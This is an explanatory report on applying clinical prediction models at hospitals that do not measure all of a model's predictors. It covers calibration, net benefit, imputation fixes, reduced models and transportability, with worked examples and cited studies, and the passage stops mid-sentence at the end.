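# Using clinical prediction models at hospitals that do not collect all their variables

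## What does it mean for a model to need data a hospital does not collect?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of an event, such as death or a heart attack, within a stated time. The facts a model uses are called predictors (also features, inputs or covariates) and can include age, sex, laboratory results and measurements from a scan. Doctors use the estimated risk to decide whether to order another test, start a treatment, refer the patient or send them home.

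*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 prediction models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few are in routine use, which Collins and colleagues attribute to small samples, incomplete reporting and the lack of a clear link to a clinical decision, among other things. Another obstacle is that a model developed at a well-equipped research hospital may require a measurement that other hospitals do not make.

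Traditionally these models are regression equations, and the logistic kind is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a model for death in hospital among patients with a severe infection has two predictors, age in years and blood lactate in millimoles per litre. (Lactate tends to rise when the tissues are short of blood flow.) With invented coefficients, the model might be:

score = −5 + 0.03 × age + 0.3 × lactate

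risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A 60-year-old with a lactate of 4 has a score of −2 and so a risk of about 12%. With a lactate of 1, the score would be −2.9 and the risk about 5%. At a hospital that does not measure lactate, the doctor can fill in every term but that one, and so cannot calculate the score. Machine learning models use more complex calculations, but most of them also require a value for every predictor.

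### From the development setting to the deployment site

A model's coefficients come from the development setting, the hospitals or cohorts whose patients researchers used to build it. A model appears to perform best on those patients, so developers first correct for this by resampling their own data (internal validation). External validation comes later and is a harder test. As *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes it, evaluators obtain data that were not used in development, apply the formula unchanged, compare the predicted risks with patients' outcomes, assess whether decisions based on those risks would do more good than harm, and report the results. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses eight predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its coefficients come from 2,188 patients in one part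 of a large trial, and the test uses the trial's other 38,642 patients, whose records include all eight predictors.

Riley and colleagues require validation data to contain, at minimum, the outcome and every predictor in the model. A hospital that never records one of the eight predictors therefore cannot run the standard check on its own patients, let alone use the model, and the published evidence about a model will tend to come from places that measured all its variables. Riley and colleagues also observe that most existing models come with no instructions for handling a predictor that is missing when a doctor wants a prediction.

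The deployment site is the hospital, clinic or region that means to use the model. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cardiovascular disease model built on adults admitted to hospitals in Manchester. Someone might extend it to all UK hospitals, a population that includes the original one, or to primary care, where the patients are a different group. Either would be transporting the model, in the plain sense of using it in a population other than the one it was built on. The case mix (the make-up of a site's patients by age, severity and how common the outcome is) will usually differ between the two populations. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, described in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues,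 2023), 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the other centres. A difference in case mix alone can make a model do worse at a new site, even when every predictor is present.

### How to tell whether predictions are any good

Three measures recur throughout the literature, and figures from one model, ADNEX, can illustrate all three. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

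The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, so in 91% of such pairs the woman with cancer had the higher predicted risk. The c-statistic extends this idea to outcomes followed over time. What counts as a high value depends on the field. A value of 0.8 may be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 may be high where prediction is hard. Small development samples can also inflate the apparent value, which is measured on the same patients used to fit the model. When Collins and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from the records of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted a model to each, the smallest samples gave apparent values from 0.7 to just under 1, while the model fitted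 to all the patients reached 0.815.

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Divide every ADNEX probability by 100 and it stays at 0.91, while even the women at extreme risk now appear safe. Hence the need for calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who have the outcome. To measure it, evaluators fit a second small regression at the new site:

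log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

The calibration intercept is the value of a with b held at 1. Its ideal is 0, and a positive value means that the predicted risks are too low on average. The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression estimates it as well. Its ideal is 1, and a smaller value means that the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, but its intercept of 0.81 shows that they were too low on average. The predicted risks added up to roughly 353 cancers, and there were 434. The heart attack model predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths overall, but its slope was 0.72, so its predictions were too extreme.

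A poorly calibrated model can select too many patients for treatment, even if its AUROC is as high as that of a better-calibrated model. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models for ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the American Framingham model. But the Framingham version overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

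The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to local outcomes without refitting the whole model. The simplest version changes only the intercept, which corrects the average level of the risks but not their spread. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports using this version in Kenya for Smart Triage, a model for sick children in facilities with few resources. Logistic recalibration estimates both an intercept and a slope from local outcomes, so it can correct both the level and the spread. Neither version changes the ranking of patients, so neither can raise the AUROC or restore the information lost with a missing predictor.

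Net benefit moves from predictions to decisions. It requires a treatment threshold t, the risk at or above which doctor and patient would act. With n patients, TP true positives (patients above the threshold who have the outcome) and FP false positives (patients above it who do not):

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

The last factor weights false positives relative to true positives. A threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so anyone who adopts it accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and each false positive subtracts a ninth of a true positive. At that threshold, ADNEX classified 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not, so its net benefit was 414/894 − 164/894 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent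 to finding 7 patients with the disease in every 100 and treating nobody unnecessarily.

This number is hard to interpret without comparing it to the alternatives. Giving all 894 women extensive surgery, without using a model, scores 0.43 on the same formula. A model with an AUROC of 0.91 therefore adds only one or two true positives per 100 women at this threshold. The gain is small because cancer was so common in the group that operating on everyone was already a reasonable policy.

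### Three kinds of missing predictor

"We don't have that variable" can describe three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the hospital does not record the predictor for any of its patients. Such a predictor is called unmeasured or, more technically, "systematically missing". *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline for studies that pool several hospitals or cohorts, asks researchers to state whether and how they imputed such variables. Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate based on recorded values. The hospital's own data cannot show what values of an unmeasured predictor are normal there, or how they relate to age, blood pressure and the other predictors, so this information has to come from elsewhere.

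A selectively measured predictor is recorded for only some patients, usually those a clinician is worried about. The hospital's data therefore come from an unrepresentative group, and the existence of a result is itself a clue to the patient's health. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* notes that the perceived need for a blood test may be informative in this way. Urine albumin, an early sign of kidney damage, is often measured selectively. Guidelines recommend a yearly test for everyone with diabetes, but *Underutilization of albuminuria screening in adults with diabetes mellitus or hypertension*, a review of 30 studies with over 29 million patients, found that only about one in five high-risk patients were tested in routine care. That estimate depends heavily on a single large American dataset. A calculation that gave the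 smaller studies more weight arrived at 49%, with a margin of uncertainty from 7% to 93%, so the review gives little indication of the rate at any particular hospital.

The remaining case, and the hardest to notice, is when the site measures the predictor in every patient but uses a different device, unit or definition. Some laboratories report the ratio of urine albumin to creatinine in milligrams per gram and others in milligrams per millimole, and the usual upper limit of normal is 30 on the first scale and 3.39 on the second. Some laboratories do not always report an exact value. In *Association of albuminuria with incident atrial fibrillation in healthy older adults*, a study of Australian and American volunteers, 79% of results were exact values, and the others were ranges or entries of the form "less than". Definitions can also differ between clinicians. The 2023 paper on validation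 describes 2,407 women with ovarian tumours whom 40 clinicians examined at 19 hospitals. A fifth of the variation in whether a woman was recorded as using hormonal therapy was due to which clinician assessed her, and a later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what the term covered.

A hospital may record a variable but measure it differently from how it was measured in the development data. No values are missing, so the software returns a risk for every patient, but that risk may be wrong. Even more careful measurement can make the model perform worse, because a coefficient estimated from rough measurements is suited to rough measurements.

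The same predictor can fall under any of the three headings, depending on the hospital. A remedy for missing urine albumin values that works at a hospital that tests a fifth of its patients may be useless at a clinic that tests none.

### Why research hospitals measure more

The first reason is the study protocol. A research team decides in advance what to measure and measures it in everyone, whether or not the patient seems to need it. The volunteers in the albumin study gave urine samples at annual visits. In *Capillary lactate concentration on admission of normotensive trauma patients*, a nurse took lactate from a fingertip or ear lobe of each patient on arrival, while the ordinary laboratory test still required a physician's order. The second reason is equipment and staff, including an on-site laboratory, scanners, and people trained to use them. The third is record-keeping. *Validity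 of Routinely Collected Swedish Data*, a check on a surgical database, found that records of 11 variables chosen beforehand were more complete at academic hospitals than at non-academic ones, and at hospitals with more than 350 beds than at smaller ones.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reviewers of prediction models, includes the question of whether the predictors were available at the time the model was meant to be used. The answer can differ between hospitals, because the university hospital where a model was developed may collect predictors that a nearby district hospital does not.

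Lactate can be measured from a drop of blood with a handheld meter, but *Improving sepsis care in Africa* reports that the test may be unavailable in many settings on the continent. The article suggests that doctors without it use capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure. It cites a trial in Chile in which 28-day mortality was similar whether treatment was guided by lactate or refill time. A doctor can switch to refill time at the bedside, but a formula with a coefficient for lactate can't take refill time in its place.

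The concentration of albumin in urine is too low for simple colour-based methods to measure. *MyACR*, a paper on a portable alternative, explains that the standard approach requires automated machines, costly analyses and skilled technicians, which primary care clinics in many countries do not have. Uterine artery Doppler, an ultrasound measurement of blood flow in the arteries that supply the womb, is even harder to obtain. Some models use it to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, but an ordinary antenatal clinic may have neither the machine nor anyone trained in the technique.

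When a hospital does not collect all of a model's predictors, hospitals and developers usually either keep the full model and use it only where every predictor is measured, or drop the predictors the site lacks and refit a reduced model on those that remain. The rest of this report examines how many patients each choice leaves without a prediction, and how much worse its predictions are than they could have been.

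## What happens to a prediction when one variable is missing?

Let Z be a predictor that a hospital never measures, and let X be the predictors it records. In the invented model for severe infection, Z could be lactate and X could be age. The hospital must either substitute a number for lactate or refit the model without it.

### Crude fixes

The quickest fix is to delete the term 0.3 × lactate and calculate the score from the remaining terms. This is the same as entering a lactate of zero, a value that does not occur in living patients. The hospital can instead enter a normal lactate for everyone, or the average lactate from the development setting.

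Suppose that three in four of the hospital's 60-year-olds have a lactate of 1 and the fourth has a lactate of 9, and that the full model is correct. Their risks are then 5.2% and 37.8%, and 13.3% of them die. Every crude fix gives a lower figure:

| Value entered for lactate | Predicted risk for every 60-year-old |
|---|---|
| None (term deleted, same as 0) | 3.9% |
| 1 (normal) | 5.2% |
| 3 (the average) | 9.1% |
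| Actual share who die | 13.3% |

Deleting the lactate term fails because the intercept of −5 is only right for a score that includes lactate. Entering a normal value treats the sickest patients as if their lactate were healthy. Entering the average lactate gives a risk below the average risk, because the logistic curve bends upward at low risks, so a very high lactate raises the risk by more than a low lactate reduces it. The average also ignores everything else about the patient, so a stable 30-year-old and an 80-year-old in shock get the same value. Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, note that inserting the mean works only for the average individual.

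The direction of the error depends on how the developers coded the predictor. If Z is a yes-or-no variable coded 1 for "present", deleting its term amounts to assuming that nobody has it. If the developers subtracted the average from each predictor before fitting, deleting the term is the same as inserting the average.

In a model like this one, each fix adds a constant to every patient's score, so all the fixes give the same AUROC even though their predicted risks differ more than twofold.

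Even so, according to Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024) in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, hospitals have adopted only simple kinds of imputation in practice, such as inserting the mean, because their record systems cannot easily run anything more elaborate. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* recommends estimating the missing value for each patient rather than omitting the predictor or inserting an overall mean. It also describes a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The electronic record calculated the risks during anaesthesia, when the doctor could no longer ask the patient for missing facts.

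### Refitting without the missing predictor

Recalibrating the intercept would correct the average risk, but the coefficients of the other predictors would still be wrong. The age coefficient of 0.03 applies to patients who differ by a year in age but have the same lactate. Without lactate, the model needs an age coefficient for patients who differ by a year in age and may also differ in lactate. If older patients tend to have higher lactate, this coefficient should be larger because age partly indicates lactate.

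Sun and colleagues derive the size of the change. They regress the missing part of the score on the remaining predictors and add the result to the original coefficients. Suppose that average lactate rises with age as 0.6 + 0.04 × age. Then

reduced score = (−5 + 0.3 × 0.6) + (0.03 + 0.3 × 0.04) × age = −4.82 + 0.042 × age

The age coefficient has grown by 40%. In a model with more predictors, the coefficients of those most closely related to lactate would change most, and a predictor unrelated to lactate would keep the same coefficient.

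This method needs only the published coefficients and a sample of patients with every predictor recorded. But because it averages scores, it again gives 9.1% for a 60-year-old. Developers who still have the original data can avoid this by refitting the model to patients' outcomes. The sample is a bigger obstacle. Sun and colleagues say the sample should come from the hospital where the model will be used, and in their simulations the method held up well when that hospital's patients differed from the development cohort. An older method that uses only information from the development cohort was less robust in some of those scenarios. But a hospital that never measures lactate has no such sample and must get the 0.04 from somewhere else.

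Mercaldo and Blume describe two ways to fit a reduced model, which leaves out the missing variable Z. Developers can fit it to patients with Z recorded and ignore Z, but the predictions are then reliable only if patients without Z are not systematically different. Developers can avoid that assumption by fitting the model only to patients without Z. If a hospital never measures Z, this requires data on the hospital's own patients and their outcomes. Most reduced models come from the development setting, so they rely on the first method's assumption.

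### Why a reduced model depends on the site

A reduced model estimates the risk among patients with the same X, whatever their Z. That risk is an average over the values of Z:

P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | X, Z) dP(Z | X)

Here P(Y | X, Z) is the risk that a correct full model would give. The integral averages this risk over the values of Z, weighting each value by how common it is among patients with the same X. The coefficients of a reduced model therefore depend on how common each value of Z was in the development setting, even though Z is not in the formula.

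Take a group of patients with identical X. Their risk is 40% if Z is present and 10% if it is absent, at both hospitals. Z is present in 20% of the group at the development setting and in 50% at the new site. The true average risks are:

development setting: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

new site: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The reduced model gives 16% at both hospitals, which is correct at the first and much too low at the second. The full model would be correct at both. Imputing Z at the second hospital from the development data would give 16% again, because this imputation assumes that 20% of patients have Z.

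Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, proves that when the full model holds in both populations, the reduced model without Z can fail only if Z differs in frequency between them among patients with the same X, and Z predicts the outcome beyond what X predicts. Delord compares patients who had a test with the whole population they came from, but the algebra is the same for two hospitals. The reduced model still holds if Z is more common at the new hospital only because the patients there are older, and age is in the model, because Z is then equally common among patients of the same age at both hospitals.

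Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) produced the effect with real data from outside medicine in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person was employed, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Education helps predict employment in any state, so some of the nine-point gain may reflect a model that is more accurate in general rather than one that transfers better between states.

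### Lost information and miscalibration

At the new site, the reduced model's predictions are too low on average, and it gives the same risk to patients whose real risk is 40% as to patients whose real risk is 10%. Both faults can be measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and predicting 50% for everyone always scores 0.25. A quarter of the group at the new site have the outcome, so predicting 16% for everyone scores 0.25 × 0.84² + 0.75 × 0.16² = 0.1956.

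Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

E is the average over patients. S is the predicted risk, C is the share of patients with that predicted risk who have the outcome, and Q is the risk given all the information considered, here X and Z. For the reduced model at the new site, S is 0.16, C is 0.25, and Q is 0.40 for half the patients and 0.10 for the rest.

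- Miscalibration is (0.16 − 0.25)² = 0.0081.
- Lost information is 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.40)² + 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.10)² = 0.0225. This is the variance of the true risks among patients whom the reduced model cannot tell apart, or E[Var(P(Y | X, Z) | X)].
- The remaining 0.165 is uncertainty that even the full model would leave.

Recalibration at the new site would raise the prediction from 16% to 25%, which would remove the 0.0081 but not the 0.0225, because any adjustment based only on the predicted risk gives patients with the same prediction the same new one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If half of patients have a risk of 90% and half a risk of 10%, a model that gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than if it predicted each patient's true risk.

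Differences in Brier score are hard to picture, so the table also shows the net benefit for a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more.

| Model used at the new site | Risk given if Z present | Risk given if Z absent | Brier score | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced, as delivered | 16% | 16% | 0.1956 | 0 |
| Reduced, after recalibration | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
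| Full | 40% | 10% | 0.1650 | 0.125 |

Clinicians who follow the reduced model as delivered treat nobody in this group. After recalibration they treat everybody, which is better but includes the half whose risk is only 10%. With the full model, they treat only the higher-risk half. Recalibration recovers about a quarter of the loss in Brier score and half of the loss in net benefit. These proportions are specific to this example and would be different if Z were a weak predictor or equally common at both hospitals.

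A developer who tested the reduced model in the development setting would underestimate how much information it loses without Z. The loss there is only 0.0144, because most patients lack Z and the group is more uniform.

Recalibration may also leave some miscalibration. In the example every patient has the same X, so a single shift is enough. If Z were more common at the new site only among older patients, changing the intercept would leave the predicted risks of older patients too low and make those of younger patients too high. The hospital would also have to re-estimate the age coefficient, which requires data on more local outcomes.

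A predictor correlated with Z reduces both losses. Suppose both hospitals also record a bedside sign that appears in 80% of patients with Z and 20% of those without it, and that adds no information about the outcome once Z is known. A reduced model that includes the sign predicts a risk of 25% when it is present and about 12% when it is absent. The sign is more common at the new site, so the average prediction there rises from 16% to about 18% without recalibration. The lost information falls from 0.0225 to 0.0144 and the miscalibration from 0.0081 to 0.0049. The model still underestimates the risk because it was developed where Z is rarer.

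### The conditions for transport

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, state two conditions under which data from one population can support predictions in another. The main one is that the outcome is independent of the site given the measured predictors:

P(Y | X, development setting) = P(Y | X, deployment site)

One condition is that two patients with the same predictor values have the same risk wherever they are treated. The other, positivity, is that every combination of predictor values found at the deployment site can also occur in the development setting. A model built only on adults does not meet this second condition when it is used for children.

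Dropping predictors makes positivity easier to satisfy, since there are fewer combinations to cover, but it usually makes independence harder to satisfy. Hospitals may differ in how common a predictor is without violating independence as long as the model includes it, because independence concerns patients with the same predictor values. Once the predictor is dropped, that difference makes risk differ between hospitals for patients who have the same values of the remaining predictors. In the two-hospital example, independence holds given X and Z, since the risks are 40% and 10% at both hospitals, but fails given X alone. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that the predictors needed to satisfy the condition may far outnumber those that are practical to include in a model. Even a model with all its variables available may therefore have too few predictors to satisfy it.

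When populations differ, analysts often reweight the data, refitting the model with more weight on development patients who resemble those at the new site. In simulations by Steingrimsson and colleagues, reweighting reduced the average squared error in the target population from 66.3 to 58.0 when the model had the wrong shape (a straight line fitted to a curve). When the shape was right, reweighting raised the error slightly, from 45.8 to 46.2. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) likewise notes that weighting has no direct benefit for an individual prediction when the predictors are observed. Reweighting also cannot correct for an unmeasured Z, because the weights depend only on X. All patients in the example have the same X, so they get the same weight and the prediction stays at 16%.

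Knowing how common each value of Z is at the new site would help more. Ploddi and colleagues describe a formula that averages the development setting's risks for each value of Z, weighted by how frequent those values are at the new site. They illustrate it with the risk of a heart attack, where Z is the size of the plaque in the coronary arteries. For the two hospitals, the formula gives 25% without using any local outcomes. A hospital might get the frequencies by measuring Z once in a sample of its patients, though it would need separate frequencies for each kind of patient the model distinguishes. The predictions would still lack the information that each patient's own value of Z would have added.

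The same reasoning is also an argument for dropping only the predictors a site lacks, and keeping others that might seem redundant. Some researchers favour keeping only predictors that cause the outcome, on the grounds that causal relationships are more stable from place to place. But when Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 datasets, those with all the available predictors did better than those with only the causal ones, both in the original population and in new ones. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to unmeasured variables that affect both the predictors and the outcome and whose frequency differs between populations. Extra predictors can stand in for these variables, as the bedside sign does for Z. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with X inside every population, but a model fitted to all the populations together without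 the unmeasured variable estimated that it fell. Adding a stand-in improved the predictions.

### Testing how much a failure would matter

A hospital with no local outcomes cannot check the independence condition, because it cannot compare risks at the two places. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, propose calculating how the model would perform if the condition failed by various amounts. For a yes-or-no outcome their method assumes that

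odds of the outcome at the new site = e^η × odds in the development setting

for patients with the same predictors. If η is 0 the condition holds, and a positive η means that risks are higher at the new site. In the two-hospital example the odds are 0.19 at a risk of 16% and 0.33 at a risk of 25%, so η is about 0.56.

Nobody can estimate η from the predictors alone, but a hospital may know roughly how common the outcome is among its patients. Each overall rate implies a value of η, so a plausible range for one gives a plausible range for the other. Steingrimsson and colleagues tried this with data from a study of coronary artery surgery, predicting death within ten years. They treated patients who had declined to join a randomised trial as the development population and patients in the trial as the target. The death rate among those who had declined was 18.6%. Target rates from half to double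 that figure implied values of η from −0.95 to 1.25 and estimated Brier scores from 0.11 to 0.27, the upper end of which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone.

The range is so wide because the assumed death rates vary widely. It would be much narrower for a hospital that knew its death rate to within a few percentage points. The method also applies the same η to every patient, but a missing predictor may raise risks in some groups and leave others unchanged.

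### When the full model fails too

The two-hospital example assumes that the full model is correct at both hospitals, but real full models often are not. Lasko and Strobl (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, emphasise clinical practices that differ between sites and so alter the data. They also cite the physician Alvan Feinstein's old argument that probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed because the accuracy, prevalence and even definitions of clinical observations varied from place to place. Treatment policy can have a similar effect. Ploddi and colleagues give the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, which some centres may prescribe more readily than others. A prescription indicates high risk at a centre that gives statins only to the patients at highest risk, but it provides little information about a patient at a centre where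 nearly everyone receives them.

Delord's algebra separates such changes from the effect of leaving out Z. Suppose that care at the new site is worse, so that the risks are 45% with Z and 15% without it. With half the patients having Z, the average risk is 30%, and the reduced model's 16% is 14 percentage points too low. Nine of those points come from Z being more common and five from the higher risks. Measuring Z would remove the nine, and the hospital would still have to recalibrate the full model to remove the five. (If the risks had changed by different amounts in patients with and without Z, there would be an interaction term as well.)

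The two effects can also cancel. If better care at the new site had cut the risks to 25% with Z and 7% without it, the average would be 16%. The reduced model would then be perfectly calibrated, while the full model, which predicts 40% and 10%, would overestimate everyone's risk. Good calibration of a reduced model at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that the missing predictor is unimportant there.

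Sometimes dropping a predictor is the right choice even when the site could record it. Ploddi and colleagues discuss "shortcut" predictors, which are associated with the outcome only because of a peculiarity of one site. Their example is a watermark from a hospital that specifically admitted covid-19 patients. A model could use the watermark to predict covid-19 very well on the data it was built on, but the watermark would be useless anywhere else.

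## What is lost by using the model only where every variable is measured?

There is a good case for leaving a model unchanged and using it only where every predictor is available. Evaluators test a particular formula and set of inputs, and their results don't carry over to a version with a term deleted or an average inserted. A model that gives no answer when an input is missing cannot produce errors like those of the crude fixes for missing lactate, one of which turned a 13.3% risk of death into 3.9%. Its users also stay within its intended use, meaning the patients, timing and purpose for which the developers offered it.

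Using the model only where every variable is measured may also encourage hospitals to measure more, because a doctor who needs a test result to calculate a risk has one more reason to order the test. Walker and Lees (2026), in *Predicting kidney failure risk without albuminuria*, point out that urine albumin warns of heart disease and death as well as kidney failure, and that it helps determine who qualifies for some newer kidney drugs.

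A health system can restrict a model by site or by patient. If it restricts by site, a hospital that never measures one of the predictors does not use the model at all, so equipment and budgets determine which patients go without a prediction. If it restricts by patient, a hospital uses the model for patients whose predictors have all been measured and relies on ordinary judgement for the rest. Who goes without a prediction then depends on which patients clinicians choose to test.

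### Hospitals and clinics that cannot run the model

Few of the many published models for pre-eclampsia suit an ordinary antenatal clinic. Antwi, Amoakoh-Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic review of prediction models for gestational hypertension and preeclampsia*, reviewed 40 studies of models that use information from the first 20 weeks of pregnancy. Of these models, 77% combined the mother's characteristics with biomarkers, which in their count include ultrasound measurements. Uterine artery Doppler appeared in 17 of the 40 studies, and two placental proteins measured in the mother's blood, PAPP-A and PlGF, appeared in 16 each. Only six models came from Africa or Latin America, two each from Ghana, Brazil and Chile.

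The International Prediction of Pregnancy Complications network (IPPIC) pools data from many pregnancy studies. In its protocol, *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, Allotey, Snell and colleagues (2017) set a rule that each model would be tested only in studies that had recorded all its predictors. They noted that an unmeasured predictor might be imputed from the other studies, but ruled this out for practical reasons.

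Snell, Allotey and colleagues (2020), in *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia*, used data from 11 British cohorts with 217,415 women and tested each model only where all its predictors were measured. They found 131 published models, of which only 67 came with a complete equation. They could test 24 of these 67, because the datasets lacked predictors that the other 43 (64%) needed.

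Most of the 24 models used only facts that a midwife could collect with a questionnaire, scales and a blood pressure cuff. Models that needed more had far less data available to test them:

| Predictors | Models tested | Cohorts available per model | Most women available for any one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical characteristics only | 15 | 1 to 8 | 213,532 |
| Clinical characteristics and blood markers | 5 | 1 to 3 | 59,892 |
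| Clinical characteristics and ultrasound | 4 | 1 | 4,212 |

These cohorts came from research studies and registries, so an ordinary clinic could probably run even fewer of the models. But a clinic loses something only if the models it can't run predict well. Most of the 24 had c-statistics between 0.6 and 0.7, and their predictions tended to be too extreme. Of the four ultrasound models, two had c-statistics of 0.61 and one had 0.53, which is close to guessing. The fourth had 0.91, but in a cohort with only ten cases of the early-onset disease it was meant to predict. On this evidence, a clinic without Doppler equipment lost little by being unable to use the first three.

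Missing predictors also limited the study *Diagnostic prediction models for bacterial meningitis in children*. Its dataset contained 36 of the 45 predictors used in 25 published models, and the researchers excluded seven models that needed two or more of the missing ones. For one other model, they instead accepted neck stiffness as a substitute for two related bedside signs. For another, they entered the median value for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, which gave almost the same predictions as leaving it out.

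Sites that lack a predictor differ systematically from those that measure it. *Preparedness of primary health care facilities*, a survey of 33 rural and 33 urban clinics in Osun State, Nigeria, found that none of the rural clinics and only two of the urban ones could measure creatinine, the blood test normally used to estimate kidney function. In each group, 3% could measure cholesterol. A third of the rural clinics had dipsticks for urine protein, compared with 42% of the urban ones. Almost none of these clinics could use a kidney model that requires creatinine, even one with few other predictors.

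US figures show which hospitals use predictive models, but not which lack the predictors. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 69% of which used predictive AI. After adjustment for other characteristics, critical access hospitals (a federal category of small and mostly rural hospitals) were 8.2 percentage points less likely to use it, and hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6.0 points less likely. Belonging to a hospital group made a bigger difference (24 points), as did having the market-leading record system (21 points). A hospital may therefore go without a model because it lacks money, staff or suitable software, even if it measures every variable. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published work,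 also reports that rural centres have too little data, poor-quality data and weak technical infrastructure.

### Patients who never had the test

A hospital that owns the equipment may still use it for only some patients. The kidney failure risk equation estimates the chance that someone with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. It uses age, sex, estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, calculated from creatinine) and the ratio of albumin to creatinine in urine. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends that general practitioners use the equation and refer patients whose five-year risk is above 5%.

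*Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* (Cleary, Prieto Merino and colleagues, 2026) identified 116,158 adults in Stockholm with moderate or severe chronic kidney disease. Only 23.0% had a urine albumin result from the year before they entered the study or the three months after. Half of those tested had diabetes, compared with 16% of those not tested. The untested patients were older (median age 80, compared with 74) and more often women (61%, compared with 46%).

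Walker, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the kidney failure risk equation implementation in routine clinical practice*, found a higher rate in Glasgow, where 44.5% of 10,874 patients had a test result within six months of meeting the criteria for kidney disease. Doctors had tested 48.9% of the men and 41.5% of the women, 61.5% of people with diabetes and 38.9% of those without, and 34.8% of people over 80. The rate was almost the same in the most deprived areas (45.5%) as in the least deprived (45.7%). After adjustment for age, sex and illness, the odds of a test were 11% higher in the least deprived areas, but the margin of uncertainty extended to no difference. Restricting the model to tested patients in Glasgow would mainly exclude very old people, women and people without diabetes.

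Doctors tend to test patients at higher risk, so the tested group contains a disproportionate share of the outcomes. Of the 989 Glasgow patients who had kidney failure, 594 (60%) were among the 44.5% of all patients who were tested. The other 395 had no test, so their doctors could not have used the equation around the time of diagnosis.

Hospital data show the same pattern more strongly. Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, present a method for compressing a machine learning model into a short formula based on laboratory tests. Their formula for the risk of dying in hospital is

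blood urea nitrogen × glucose × (red cell distribution width)² / albumin²

where red cell distribution width measures how much a patient's red blood cells vary in size. They derived it from MIMIC-IV, a database with 434,542 hospital admissions, 2.4% of which ended in death. To compare the formula fairly with older scores, they kept only the admissions with every measurement that any of the scores needed. This left 28,988 admissions with a mortality of 6.5%.

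Meirman and colleagues describe these admissions as about 6.7% of the database, but that figure makes the loss look worse than it was. They had set aside only 130,634 admissions for testing, and the 28,988 are 22% of those. A hospital using the formula by itself would need only its four measurements, which keeps more patients:

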